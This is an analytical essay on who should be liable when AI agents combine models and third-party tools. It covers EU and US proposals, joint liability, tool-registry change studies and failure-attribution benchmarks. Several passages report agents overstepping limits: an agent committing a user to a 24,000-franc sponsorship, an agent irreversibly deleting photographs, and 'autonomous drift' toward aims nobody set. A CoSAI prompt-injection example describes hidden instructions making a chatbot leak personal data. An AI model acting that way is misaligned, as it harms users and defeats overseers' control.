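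The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would let people sue the developer of an AI system for defective design or failure to warn. The Senate Judiciary Committee summary defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system, for their own use or somebody else's. The bill's text allows for AI systems that operate with other software. The maker of the CV-ranking tool would therefore be a developer if the tool is itself AI, while the hobbyist whose tool deletes files by a few fixed rules probably would not.

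The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of powerful AI, has written a model bill for US states that would treat developers of frontier models as manufacturers, except where a third party has "substantially altered the model". If a court read those words as the Commission reads its own test for modified models, connecting tools would not count as substantial alteration, and the developer would remain the manufacturer however many tools an agent found. The institute argues that developers control the design and testing of their models but use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix them. This argument is strong for faults in the model, but much weaker when the model behaved sensibly and the fault lay in a tool the developer had never seen.

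### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the proposal that comes closest to addressing runtime assembly. It would require very large online platforms to let agents act there on users' behalf, and in return would give the agents duties of loyalty and care. Warner released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. It is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

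The June draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would forbid an agent to pass a user's authority to any other entity, agent or AI system operated by another entity, unless the user has expressly and specifically authorised this and can withdraw the authorisation. The recipient would then owe the user the same duties as the agent. Before an AI travel agent could give an unfamiliar booking tool it had found access to the user's account on a large travel site, the user would have to approve that particular handover. The tool would also have to meet the same standards of care, privacy and record-keeping as the agent. A general setting such as "let my agent use tools" would probably not be specific enough. No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive these duties, so a host company could not remove them with a disclaimer.

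The rule would miss many cases, however. It covers agents acting on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, and a private disk is not a platform. A program that the agent installs and runs on the owner's computer is arguably not "operated by another entity". An agent that only sends a tool some text to process may not be transferring any authority, although the draft separately limits the sharing of user data to what the service reasonably needs. The rule would not help the 140 applicants, because they are not the agent's users.

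The draft also treats people who run an agent for themselves as its provider, and providers have to register with the FTC before their agents use the platforms' special interfaces. Read literally, the draft would require someone running an open-source agent at home to manage an online shopping account to register. Congress could easily fix this, but much as with volunteer tool makers, a rule written for companies catches private people who have no compliance department.

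The draft's rules on access to platforms would also suit tool registries well. A platform that rejects an agent on security or privacy grounds has to give its reasons, allow time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days) and accept an appeal to the FTC. The draft also provides for independent certification bodies, which are barred from earning most of their revenue from any single agent provider or platform. With similar rules for registries, a small tool maker could challenge a rejection by a registry operator that sells a competing tool.

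Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. Srinivasan wants legislators to make the rules for allocating losses explicit when agents from different companies combine. One option she offers is to presume that the developer of the agent directing the others bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise.

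## The case for sharing responsibility among all of them

In the home example, the hobbyist, the model developer, the host company and the owner could each have saved the photographs, and none of them knew what the others had left undone. People who favour shared responsibility see no good reason to hold one of them responsible and excuse the rest. They would divide the duties, the cost or both.

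### Nobody sees the whole agent

Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem". So many parties shape what an agent does that none of them has a complete view of the risks. The AI Act partly recognises this by giving different roles different duties. But a firm can't carry out its duty to oversee an assistant if it can't watch or stop the assistant's tool calls.

Gardhouse and colleagues blame part of the problem on rules that apply to fixed artefacts. The Act's classes depend mainly on a system's intended use and a model's capabilities. Neither changes when an agent gains access to a payroll database, even though the danger does. California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI that apply according to the developer's size instead. This avoids some of the classification problem but misses dangerous agents from small companies. Gardhouse and colleagues would rather have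 regulators look at the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent, and make more use of contract, tort and financial law.

Some experimental evidence supports looking at combinations. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, describes a 2024 test of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, which come from different developers. Together the models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when they worked separately. The researchers were studying people who deliberately combine models to do harm, and both models are now old, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary agents go wrong by accident. But it does show that testing two parts separately can miss what they will do together.

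None of this proves that responsibility has to be shared. Companies often don't know enough about their suppliers, and the usual remedy is to require one company to find out. The host company could learn a great deal about its agent's tools by limiting the agent to a list of them. The many-hands argument is more persuasive where even a careful host could not have found out, for example because a tool's maker changed it that morning.

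### Whether the Act's roles collapse

Osmond and Jego (2026) make the bolder claim in *Mind the Gap* that the split between provider and deployer "collapses in composite agentic architectures". In their example, a deployer takes a freely available model, wraps it in LangChain (open-source software for building agents) so it can act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. They argue that the deployer has fundamentally changed the system, and that the Act has no clear way to attribute liability for what the combination does.

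The Act covers this example better than they suggest. Whoever published the model is the provider of a general-purpose model. The company that added the software and the database access has built a new AI system. If it puts that system into service under its own name, it is both the provider and the deployer, and the two roles remain distinct. Liability is mostly a matter for other laws.

However, somebody in the example decided to connect the database. The claim is stronger in the office example, where nobody decided to connect the ranking tool, because the Act's roles still exist but it is unclear who fills one of them. Nugteren also points out that the Commission's draft guidelines cover parts that jointly serve one high-risk purpose, but not the risks that arise when separately controlled agents affect each other and no configuration has such a purpose.

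In criticising the UK data protection regulator, Osmond and Jego also argue that an agent reads more personal data than it needs because its developer failed to restrict its access. That is a good argument, but it supports holding one company responsible rather than sharing responsibility.

### Paying as one unit

The best-known European proposal for sharing liability is in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The European Commission set up the group, but its members were independent and their proposals are not law.

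The plan relies on what the group calls a "commercial and technological unit". Suppose several parties cooperate, by contract or on a similar basis, to supply different elements of such a unit, and the injured person can show that at least one element caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which one. All the parties who might be responsible are then jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of them.

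In the group's example, a homeowner adds one company's smart alarm to another company's smart-home system, which runs on a third company's platform. A fourth company installs it all. A burglar gets in, and the alarm system fails to alert the police. The first three companies have contracts about how their parts work together and how to market them. Once the homeowner has ruled out the installer and any external cause, they can sue those three companies together without working out whose part failed. The internet provider is normally not part of the unit, even if a dropped connection might have caused the failure, because a smart home needs an internet connection but not one from a particular company.

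It makes sense to hold all the companies responsible, because a single manufacturer used to make the whole alarm and the homeowner shouldn't be worse off now that several companies make it. If the homeowner had to identify the faulty part, companies would have a reason to split their products into pieces and make it unclear who did what. The companies are also in the best position to control how their parts interact, and they can agree in advance how to divide the cost of accidents.

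The group would decide what counts as a unit by looking at joint marketing, how much the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. The host company and the model developer would probably qualify, since they have a contract and the host application is useless without a model. The hobbyist looks more like the internet provider, having no contract with either company and supplying a tool the agent could have replaced. A tool maker comes closer to joint marketing if the host's own directory labels its connector "Verified" and the agent recommends the connector to users in the chat. The plan therefore works better for curated stores than for open registries, where agents assemble themselves most freely.

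The liability condition is also a problem in the home example. Every part worked roughly as intended, so the owner might struggle to show that any of them triggered liability. A court could perhaps treat the combination itself as defective, but the group's wording requires at least one element that caused the damage in a way that triggers liability.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies favored sharing only some of the liability. For technology that may cause significant harm in public places, it proposed holding the operator liable even without fault. If one party decides to use the technology and another continuously defines its features and provides backend support, the one with more control over the risk would be liable. For many agents, that would be the host company.

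### Who bears a missing share

Suppose an agent causes a loss of €100,000, and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the host company, 30% to the tool maker and 20% to the model developer. Nobody can find the tool maker, which published under an invented name.

If liability is several only, each party owes just its own share. The victim collects €50,000 from the host company and €20,000 from the model developer, and bears the missing €30,000.

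If liability is joint and several, the victim can demand the full €100,000 from the host company. The host company can then claim the others' shares from them. It recovers €20,000 from the model developer and nothing from the tool maker, so it bears €80,000. If the victim sues the model developer instead, the developer pays €100,000, recovers €50,000 from the host company, and bears €50,000, which is two and a half times its share.

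| Who bears the loss | Several only | Joint and several, victim sues the host company | Joint and several, victim sues the model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | €30,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Host company | €50,000 | €80,000 | €50,000 |
| Model developer | €20,000 | €20,000 | €50,000 |
| Tool maker | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The victim's choice of defendant seems an arbitrary way to decide which company covers the missing share. The law could instead divide it between the two remaining companies in proportion to their shares. The host company would then bear about €71,400 and the model developer about €28,600.

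There is a respectable case for several liability. One set of model rules for European tort law, which the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies discusses, makes each possible wrongdoer pay according to the probability that it caused the harm. The group accepts that this is fairer overall to everyone involved. But the victim has to collect from each of them and loses out if one is insolvent, so the group preferred joint liability towards the victim, with recourse normally limited to each party's own share. (The EU's new product liability directive also provides for joint liability.)

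The group made an exception to that limit for members of a unit. Suppose the tool maker turns up after all and pays the victim in full, which is €70,000 more than its share. It could claim the whole €70,000 from either the host company or the model developer, without working out how those two divide it.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Courts need a way to set those percentages. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes working out responsibility from the record of what the user and the agent did, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together. Yao claims that American courts can find where a plan broke down by using the rules they already have for people who hire, employ or advise each other, but doesn't claim that an agent is a true partner.

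In the simplest kind of interaction, a person controls the software step by step, and ordinary product law applies. In what Yao calls collaborative planning, the person may set the goal while the agent chooses the means. This resembles hiring an independent contractor, where the client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the methods cause harm, responsibility falls on whoever built or deployed the agent without adequate limits. In another form of collaboration, the agent gives advice and a person acts on it. For example, American lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers should have checked the cases, but Yao would shift some responsibility to the developer if the product had presented them as genuine.

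The remaining category is "autonomous drift", in which the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to an employee going off on a "frolic", for which the employer is not liable. The user would likewise not be liable, but the developer would be, even without proof of carelessness.

Yao applies the scheme to a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised end, which makes the case one of collaboration rather than drift. The main issue is then whether the software gave Heyneman a real chance to check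 such a large commitment before the agent made it.

To classify a harmful step, a court would check whether a person had set the overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connected that goal to the step, whether the agent had permission to take the step, and whether the step crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. In the home example, the owner asked for more disk space, deleting supposed duplicates was a way to get it, and the agent had access to the whole disk. But the deletion was irreversible and nobody confirmed it. On Yao's approach, the company that built the agent would probably bear most of the loss, and the owner would bear more if they had knowingly switched confirmations off.

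This method gives a clear and fairly attractive answer to how much blame the user deserves, but it is less help in dividing blame among companies. In the Davos case, Yao writes that "the developer, tool provider, or deployer may bear liability", but offers no formula for splitting it. Yao also compares the developer to someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools, whereas an agent that assembles itself finds its own tools. The method also needs a reliable log, which the company most likely to face a claim usually controls, though Yao would have courts hold missing or selective logs against that company. Nobody has yet tested the method against a body of court decisions.

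### Answering for one operation

Dividing compensation among the parties does not settle what each should have done beforehand. EU data protection law can divide duties by splitting a chain of events into separate operations. Its main duties fall on the "controller", which decides why and how to process personal data, and two organisations can be joint controllers of the same operation.

The leading example here is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (2019). Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. Visitors' browsers then sent personal data to Facebook, apparently without the visitors' knowledge, even if they had no account and never clicked the button. A consumer association objected that the shop had neither obtained visitors' consent nor properly informed them.

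The court held that the shop could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook. The shop had embedded the button to get more publicity, and so had at least implicitly agreed to the transfer, which served both companies' commercial interests. The shop therefore had to tell visitors about the collection and, where the processing relied on consent, obtain that consent for those two operations. But it was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it seemed impossible that the shop decided the purposes and means of that later processing.

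In the office example, this would make the firm responsible for sending 140 applications to the ranking company, but not for that company's later decision to train a product on them. Responsibility for the scoring is harder to assign, because the firm received and used the scores. The host company might share responsibility for the transfer, because it decided how the assistant finds tools and where it may send data.

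The comparison is imperfect because Fashion ID chose a particular company's button, while the firm did not choose the ranking service or know that it existed. A court might decide that the firm never determined the purpose of the transfer, or that it did so through the manager's request to fill the vacancy.

The same approach could replace the all-or-nothing handover of responsibility in Article 25(2) of the AI Act. Each company would answer only for what it helped decide: the host company for how the assistant selects tools, the tool maker for how the scores work, and the firm for how its managers use the ranking.

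### Tables of duties

Cloud computing companies have long used a table to divide duties with their customers. The company might secure the building and the machines, for example, while the customer manages its own passwords and settings. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), extends this idea to AI. Its table has five layers, covering the business that uses a system, its information, the application, the platform and the model. Under the framework, each component should have exactly one accountable party.

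CoSAI describes a case where an attacker hides instructions in text that a customer-service chatbot reads, to make it reveal personal details from a database. The model developer is responsible for how susceptible the model is to such instructions and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform company is responsible for isolating customers' systems so that the damage doesn't spread. The application's developer should have checked the inputs and kept the chatbot away from the personal details, and the business using it should have decided which data the chatbot could see. CoSAI expects that without this division, the model developer would blame the configuration, the platform company would blame its customer, and the application's developer would blame the model.

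This is a practical way to organise companies that already work together, but it fits an open registry less well because none of CoSAI's eight roles clearly covers a stranger who publishes a tool server. Such tables can also need replacing quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance had already divided 247 control objectives among five roles for AI services in general, but in June it published a separate model for agents, the *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026).

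Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), takes a looser approach. It warns that involving several actors can end up "diffusing accountability" and advises organisations to define who is responsible for what, internally and with outside vendors. IMDA revised the framework in May after comments from more than 60 companies, and distinguished companies that provide agent platforms from those that build systems or applications.

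Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The deployer therefore keeps the responsibility and has to negotiate help from everyone else. A bank can negotiate with a model developer it has a contract with, but not with a stranger whose tool its agent has just found.

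### Responsibility according to visibility

Nugteren would divide duties according to what each party can see. Model developers would document what they know about how their models interact with other systems, and say plainly where they hadn't tested this. The providers and deployers of the finished systems know where those systems will run, so they would have the main responsibility for testing them there. (Nugteren works on responsible AI at Microsoft, which sells both platforms and finished assistants.)

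Nugteren adds several proposals for the gaps between companies. Regulators could require tests in which systems from different providers run together, and standards bodies could create verifiable identifiers for agents. Buyers would get templates for specifying how an agent must behave alongside other systems. The provider would have to tell people when several agents contribute to one result, so an applicant could at least learn that the firm's own assistant was not the only agent involved.

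Nugteren wants the AI Office to coordinate investigations across companies after an incident. The developer of a model with systemic risk now has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, while the provider of a high-risk system reports to a national authority, so each may learn only part of what happened. Researchers and members of the public could also report suspected problems. This might matter a great deal to job applicants, because each firm sees only its own list, while an outside group could notice that the same ranking tool was marking down women at thirty firms.

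Nugteren also suggests that the Commission consider treating some agents as high-risk because of their autonomy and the sensitivity of their tools, whatever their declared purpose. Under that rule, the office assistant would have had a provider with the full set of duties before it ranked any applicants.

One weakness of dividing responsibility "according to visibility" is that a company may see a problem but be unable to act on it. The firm is closest to the hiring decision but may have nobody who can test an assistant. A company might also limit its responsibility by choosing to see less, for example by keeping less detailed records. A better rule would also cover what a company could have seen at reasonable cost.

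### When everyone is responsible

CoSAI says companies can share responsibility for a system without sharing any single task. This answers a familiar complaint about shared duties, that if the host company, the registry and the firm must all check a new tool, each can assume that another has done it. Someone has to decide whether an agent may connect to an unknown tool. CoSAI gives the company behind the agent platform primary responsibility for the safety controls on running tools, and gives the application's developer a supporting role.

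In the office example, the host company probably fills both roles. Once every task has an owner, then, the host company has the task that matters most for runtime assembly, and sharing looks much like the argument from design choice with some other responsible parties added. The idea still works, because the model developer and the tool maker keep tasks of their own. But a table can't assign duties to someone nobody expected, so it needs a default. The obvious one is that whoever let the agent connect to unknown parties takes on any task without an owner.

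Strangers also have no contract that divides responsibility among them. The 2019 unit depends on cooperation by contract or something similar, and Singapore's advice depends on vendors the organisation can name. One solution is a common contract. Shops and banks that have never dealt with each other can divide losses from card fraud because they have all accepted the rules of the same card network. A registry could likewise require host companies and commercial tool makers to accept standard terms on giving notice of changes, helping with investigations and sharing losses. These terms would not bind a hobbyist who posts a tool on a personal website, so the law would still need a rule for parties who have agreed to nothing. *Fashion ID* suggests that such a rule is possible, because the shop's duties to its visitors came from the law and not from a contract with them.

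Joint liability also means that the richest party may pay for everyone. Suppose the host company in the €100,000 case is a start-up that has gone bankrupt. The model developer, with 20% of the responsibility, would pay the whole sum and recover nothing. Large developers might then refuse to supply small host companies or require them to buy expensive insurance, which would favour the firms that already dominate the market.

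The usual reply is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the developer did something wrong while the victim may have done nothing. A large company can also spread the cost over millions of customers. This is convincing when the developer's share of responsibility is substantial, but much less so at 2%, when the developer seems to be held liable for the whole loss mainly because it has money. A legislature could set a threshold, so that a party with less than, say, 25% of the responsibility owed only its own share. But with the host company bankrupt and the tool maker missing, the victim would then recover only €20,000.

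Insurance can fill more of that gap. According to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, compulsory insurance makes more sense the more frequent or severe the harm and the less able the operator is to pay. A host company that lets its agent connect to unknown tools could be required to buy this insurance before selling the agent. The group also suggests compensation funds for people who have a valid claim but can't collect on it. In the €100,000 case, a fund could pay the tool maker's missing €30,000, so the loss wouldn't fall on the victim or the other companies. A fund would not help the owner of the photographs if a court found nobody liable.

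## Whether anyone can foresee, control or trace what the assembled agent does

A court that divides a €100,000 loss into shares of 50%, 30% and 20% assumes that someone can find out what went wrong and whose part caused it. Making the host company pay is fairer if it could have known what its agent would connect to, and making the deployer pay is fairer if the deployer could have stopped it. Since 2025, researchers have measured much of this, mostly to improve security or fix broken software.

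### Tools that change after approval

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the entire official MCP Registry in August 2026, less than a year after its first entry, and counted 21,643 servers. Most were obscure. The median server had one star on GitHub, where developers star projects they like, and 7,156 had none. A server's star count was almost unrelated to how many security weaknesses it had.

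Many of the servers do not work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) describes a test of 400 randomly drawn servers of a common type that runs on the user's own machine. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange in which a server and a host application agree how to communicate, and 37.5% never started. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects on six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned. A tool that never starts is mostly harmless, but a registry listing is no evidence that anyone maintains the tool.

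The tools that work are increasingly able to cause damage. According to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), the researcher Stein analysed 177,436 tools and found that the share of use involving tools that change something in the outside world, rather than only look things up, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

A host company that approves a tool also needs to know how long the approval stays valid. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one, and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 40.6% the change was silent, meaning that the server's description or destination changed but its identifiers did not. The comparison also found 370 servers that had moved to a different internet address under the same name, without any notice to people who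 had already installed them. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

These figures are less alarming than they look. Many of the silent changes were only rewritten descriptions, some of which presumably fixed typos. The 8,900 also exclude servers with only one published version. Across the whole registry, the share that changed falls from 51% to about 21%. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found a similar pattern in 89 days of snapshots. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed. About three-quarters never changed, and the busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes.

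The risk grows with the number of tools, though. If a host company approves ten servers at random and each has an 11.9% chance of changing within a month, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.881¹⁰, or about 72%.

Watching for changes to registry entries takes little work. In the last 30 days of the study, Bharti, who runs a scanner for registry descriptions, counted about 39 rewritten descriptions a day among nearly 19,000 servers. The registry caps each description at 100 characters, so one person could read a day's worth in about five minutes. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that have changed most in the past would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions change next, and would miss new servers entirely. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its text changes, plus a regular sweep of the whole catalogue.

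None of the 72,606 version records Kraishan collected from the registry contains a tool definition, the text that the model reads. A maker can therefore change what a tool does without changing its registry entry. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which follows the tools themselves, reports that makers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest versions of the servers studied. It also reports that the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

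Even a version number may not show whether a tool has changed. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to give different replies, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. The sample is small, and one of the seven tools reports current conditions, so its replies should change. But the result illustrates a difficulty for a host company, which often cannot tell from outside whether different replies come from a change in the tool or in the conditions it reports.

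All these studies measured servers, so they do not show how often people rewrite skills, whose instructions steer an agent directly.

A host company that lets its agent search an open registry therefore cannot foresee which version of which tool the agent will find, but it can easily foresee that some tools will be neglected and others will change after approval. The host company in the office example could have expected that a registry of more than 20,000 servers might contain something that ranks people, even without knowing about the particular CV-ranking tool.

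### Who can steer or stop the agent

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of finished products. It covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025 and records 45 kinds of information about each from public sources.

Nearly all of the agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so a change in how those three companies train their models, good or bad, would affect almost every product in the index. The host company still decides what the model can access. Of the 30 agents, 20 support MCP.

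The companies publish much less about safety. The index has eight safety-related fields for each agent, such as guardrails, internal test results and outside testing, or 240 in all. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. For 23 agents, they found nothing about outside testing. Business platforms, which a firm like the one in the office example might buy, were the worst, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat applications.

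The index covers only what companies make public and is nearly a year old, so an empty field does not prove that a company did no testing. But a small firm mostly has to rely on that company's website, and more than half of these questions had no answer there.

Deployers' practical control also varies widely. Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four ran autonomously without one. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to intervene once a task had started. Ten agents showed detailed records of their actions, while twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

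Staufer and colleagues closely examine several products, including Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot. Customers fill in templates to make their own agents. Actions need approval by default, but customers can change this, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues call the result "a joint product of the platform and the business user", and find that neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. The two do have a contract and know who the other is, which may not be true of everyone whose tools end up in an agent that assembles itself.

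Third-party tools weaken everyone's control further. A host company could reasonably block any tool that deletes files until a person approves, but it needs a way to identify those tools. MCP lets tool makers add safety annotations for this purpose, but *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* reports that 58.8% of tools lack them. Treating every unlabelled tool as dangerous would mean interrupting users for more than half of all tools, many of them harmless, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them. It would make more sense for the host to require labels only from tools that can write to a disk or send data out, a rule it can partly enforce through the permissions it grants.

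Descriptions also affect control, because the model chooses tools largely by reading them. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compares tool descriptions from five public platforms with improved versions of about the same length, so that any difference would come from the quality of the text rather than its length. The study does not cover descriptions that became wrong after the maker updated the code. Makers often modify their tools, so outdated descriptions are a serious problem for any host that relies on descriptions to decide what to allow.

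A host can also test a tool before relying on it. The method in *ProbeID* compares a tool's current replies with those saved when the host first admitted the tool. In 16 test tasks, this kind of check reduced the number of corrupted calls. A host company could build such a check into its software, but few deployers could do the same.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains why control weakens as more organisations become involved. When one organisation governs every agent in a system, it can change any of them. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each has to rely on the others to follow those rules. On the open internet there may be no common rules. The report is about agents that deal with other agents, but control weakens in much the same way when an assistant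 sends job applications to an unknown company's server.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

If nobody prevented the harm, the injured person may still be able to prove who caused it. Computer scientists study a closely related problem called failure attribution, in which they use the log of a failed run by a team of AI agents (perhaps a planner, a web searcher and a programmer) to try to identify which agent was responsible and at which step the decisive mistake occurred.

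Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing a failure to the responsible agent and the decisive step, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems, and people marked the agent and step for each one. Researchers give a language model the log of a failure and compare its answer with those marks. In the original experiments, the best method identified the right agent a little more than half the time. Accuracy was much lower for steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the benchmark's first reported step accuracy as 25.5% on one set of logs and 8.8% on the other.

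Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the same benchmark, whose shorter logs average 9 steps and longer ones 29. Anthropic's Opus 5 was best at naming the agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was best at finding the step in short logs, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was best at finding it in long ones. A model trained specifically for this task, described in *ASCon* (2026), scores higher still at finding the step, but on a different set of logs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a benchmark of 220 failures with much fuller logs, which was hard for the somewhat older models they tested.

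| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs, best scores from Zheng and colleagues | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long logs, best scores from Zheng and colleagues | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Main test set of *ASCon* | 81.6% | 63.9% |
| Full logs from Chen and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |

The differences between the top models mean little. There were apparently only 28 long logs, since every score on them is a multiple of 1/28, and Opus 4.8 found the step in just one more log than Opus 5.

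Accuracy will probably keep rising. Zheng and colleagues also found that smaller models' internal activity often pointed to the right step when their written answer did not. One small model found the right step in at most 14% of short logs when asked, but a simple statistical test on its internal activity found it in 48%. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes another approach, an AI judge that can run code and tests before deciding whether a failed programming task was the agent's fault. Its agreement with people was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, not far below the 0.93 that people reached with each other. Weaker models used as judges too often excused the agent and blamed the task.

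Some benchmark scores may overstate the models' ability, however. If the marked mistakes tend to fall at certain positions in the logs, a program can score well by guessing those positions without understanding the logs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* identifies position as the main distortion in step scores. *Who&When Pro* inserts known errors into replays of successful runs to try to avoid doubtful answers, which gives 12,326 failures with a known cause. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that this benchmark too contains cues that can reveal the answer.

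A more basic problem is that there may not be one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure, because they make different assumptions about how the system should have done the task. Chen and colleagues had to adopt a rule to get a single answer. If one agent makes a mistake that a later agent is supposed to catch but misses, they mark the later agent's step as decisive.

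That rule is sensible for fixing software, but a court could not simply borrow it, because it assumes that everyone already knows whose job it was to check. In the office example, the parties would dispute this. The decisive step is the host company's missing check if the host had a duty to stop unknown tools from receiving job applications, but it is the firm's failure to change the default if the firm had that duty. Even a perfect log would support either answer, so a court would still need a legal rule about who had to do what.

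### When each company holds part of the log

Benchmark logs come in one file, from researchers who have no reason to hide anything. After a real accident, the host company might have the user's request and the tool calls, while the tool maker has the scoring details and the registry has the search results. Each may use different clocks and identifiers and delete its records after a different number of days, and its lawyers may advise against sharing them.

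Attribution is much less accurate when information is missing. Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from their logs, leaving mainly the agents' outputs. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%, and in identifying the responsible step from 30% to 17%. They also judge that in at least 21% of the original Who&When cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. A tool maker trying to defend itself could easily have the same problem, because it sees the request its server received but not the conversation that led to it.

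Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested which parts of a log matter for tracing a failure. They built artificial runs in which a system had to update one record. Early in the faulty runs, they planted a reference to the wrong record. Nothing visibly went wrong until much later, when the system updated that record without reporting an error. With complete logs, the two best models traced the failure to the planted reference 97.2% of the time, while the worst did so 33.8% of the time.

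They then kept only the basic fields that fit directly into OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does. The models still detected nearly every failure, but none found its origin more than 0.5% of the time. In 99% of cases they attributed the failure to the step where the damage became visible. In the home example, this would mean blaming the hobbyist's tool, because it deleted the photographs, and overlooking the decision to run it on the whole disk. An incomplete log can therefore mislead a court into blaming the company whose part acted last before the harm appeared.

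When Zhu and Pu removed only the record of what the system had chosen, all five models' accuracy at identifying the origin fell to zero. The high scores on complete logs are also due in large part to the artificial task. On 218 real logs from the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the same models found the decisive step only 9.6% to 24.3% of the time.

Some models also name a single cause when the evidence is insufficient to identify one. Zhu and Pu tested five models on logs that fitted two different causes equally well. On the more detailed logs, two of the models named a single cause every time, even when told to rule out alternatives first. Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases without that instruction and in none with it. Lawyers will no doubt start bringing AI analyses of agent logs to court, and judges should ask how often the model used reports that the evidence is insufficient.

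Courts have advantages over a benchmark. They can question engineers, hear experts from both sides and order companies to hand over documents. They usually need to know which company was at fault, which is closer to identifying the responsible agent than to finding the exact step that caused the failure. But a benchmark starts from a task that clearly failed. In the office example, the assistant produced a ranked list, and somebody would first have to show that something was wrong with it.

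### A duty to keep records

In a June post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan argues that legislators should require traceability before harm occurs and courts have to improvise. Without a record of what passed between agents built by different companies, an injured person would struggle to show which one caused the harm, and a court would have no evidence for dividing fault. She points to automated trading and networks of connected devices, where attempts to reconstruct failures afterwards have repeatedly fallen short.

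She proposes requiring a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. A verifiable identity for each agent would connect the entry to a company.

The best argument for making detailed logs compulsory is that a host company that keeps them voluntarily may be collecting evidence against itself, and could lose a case that a less careful company would win for lack of proof. Requiring everyone to keep the same records would remove the less careful company's advantage.

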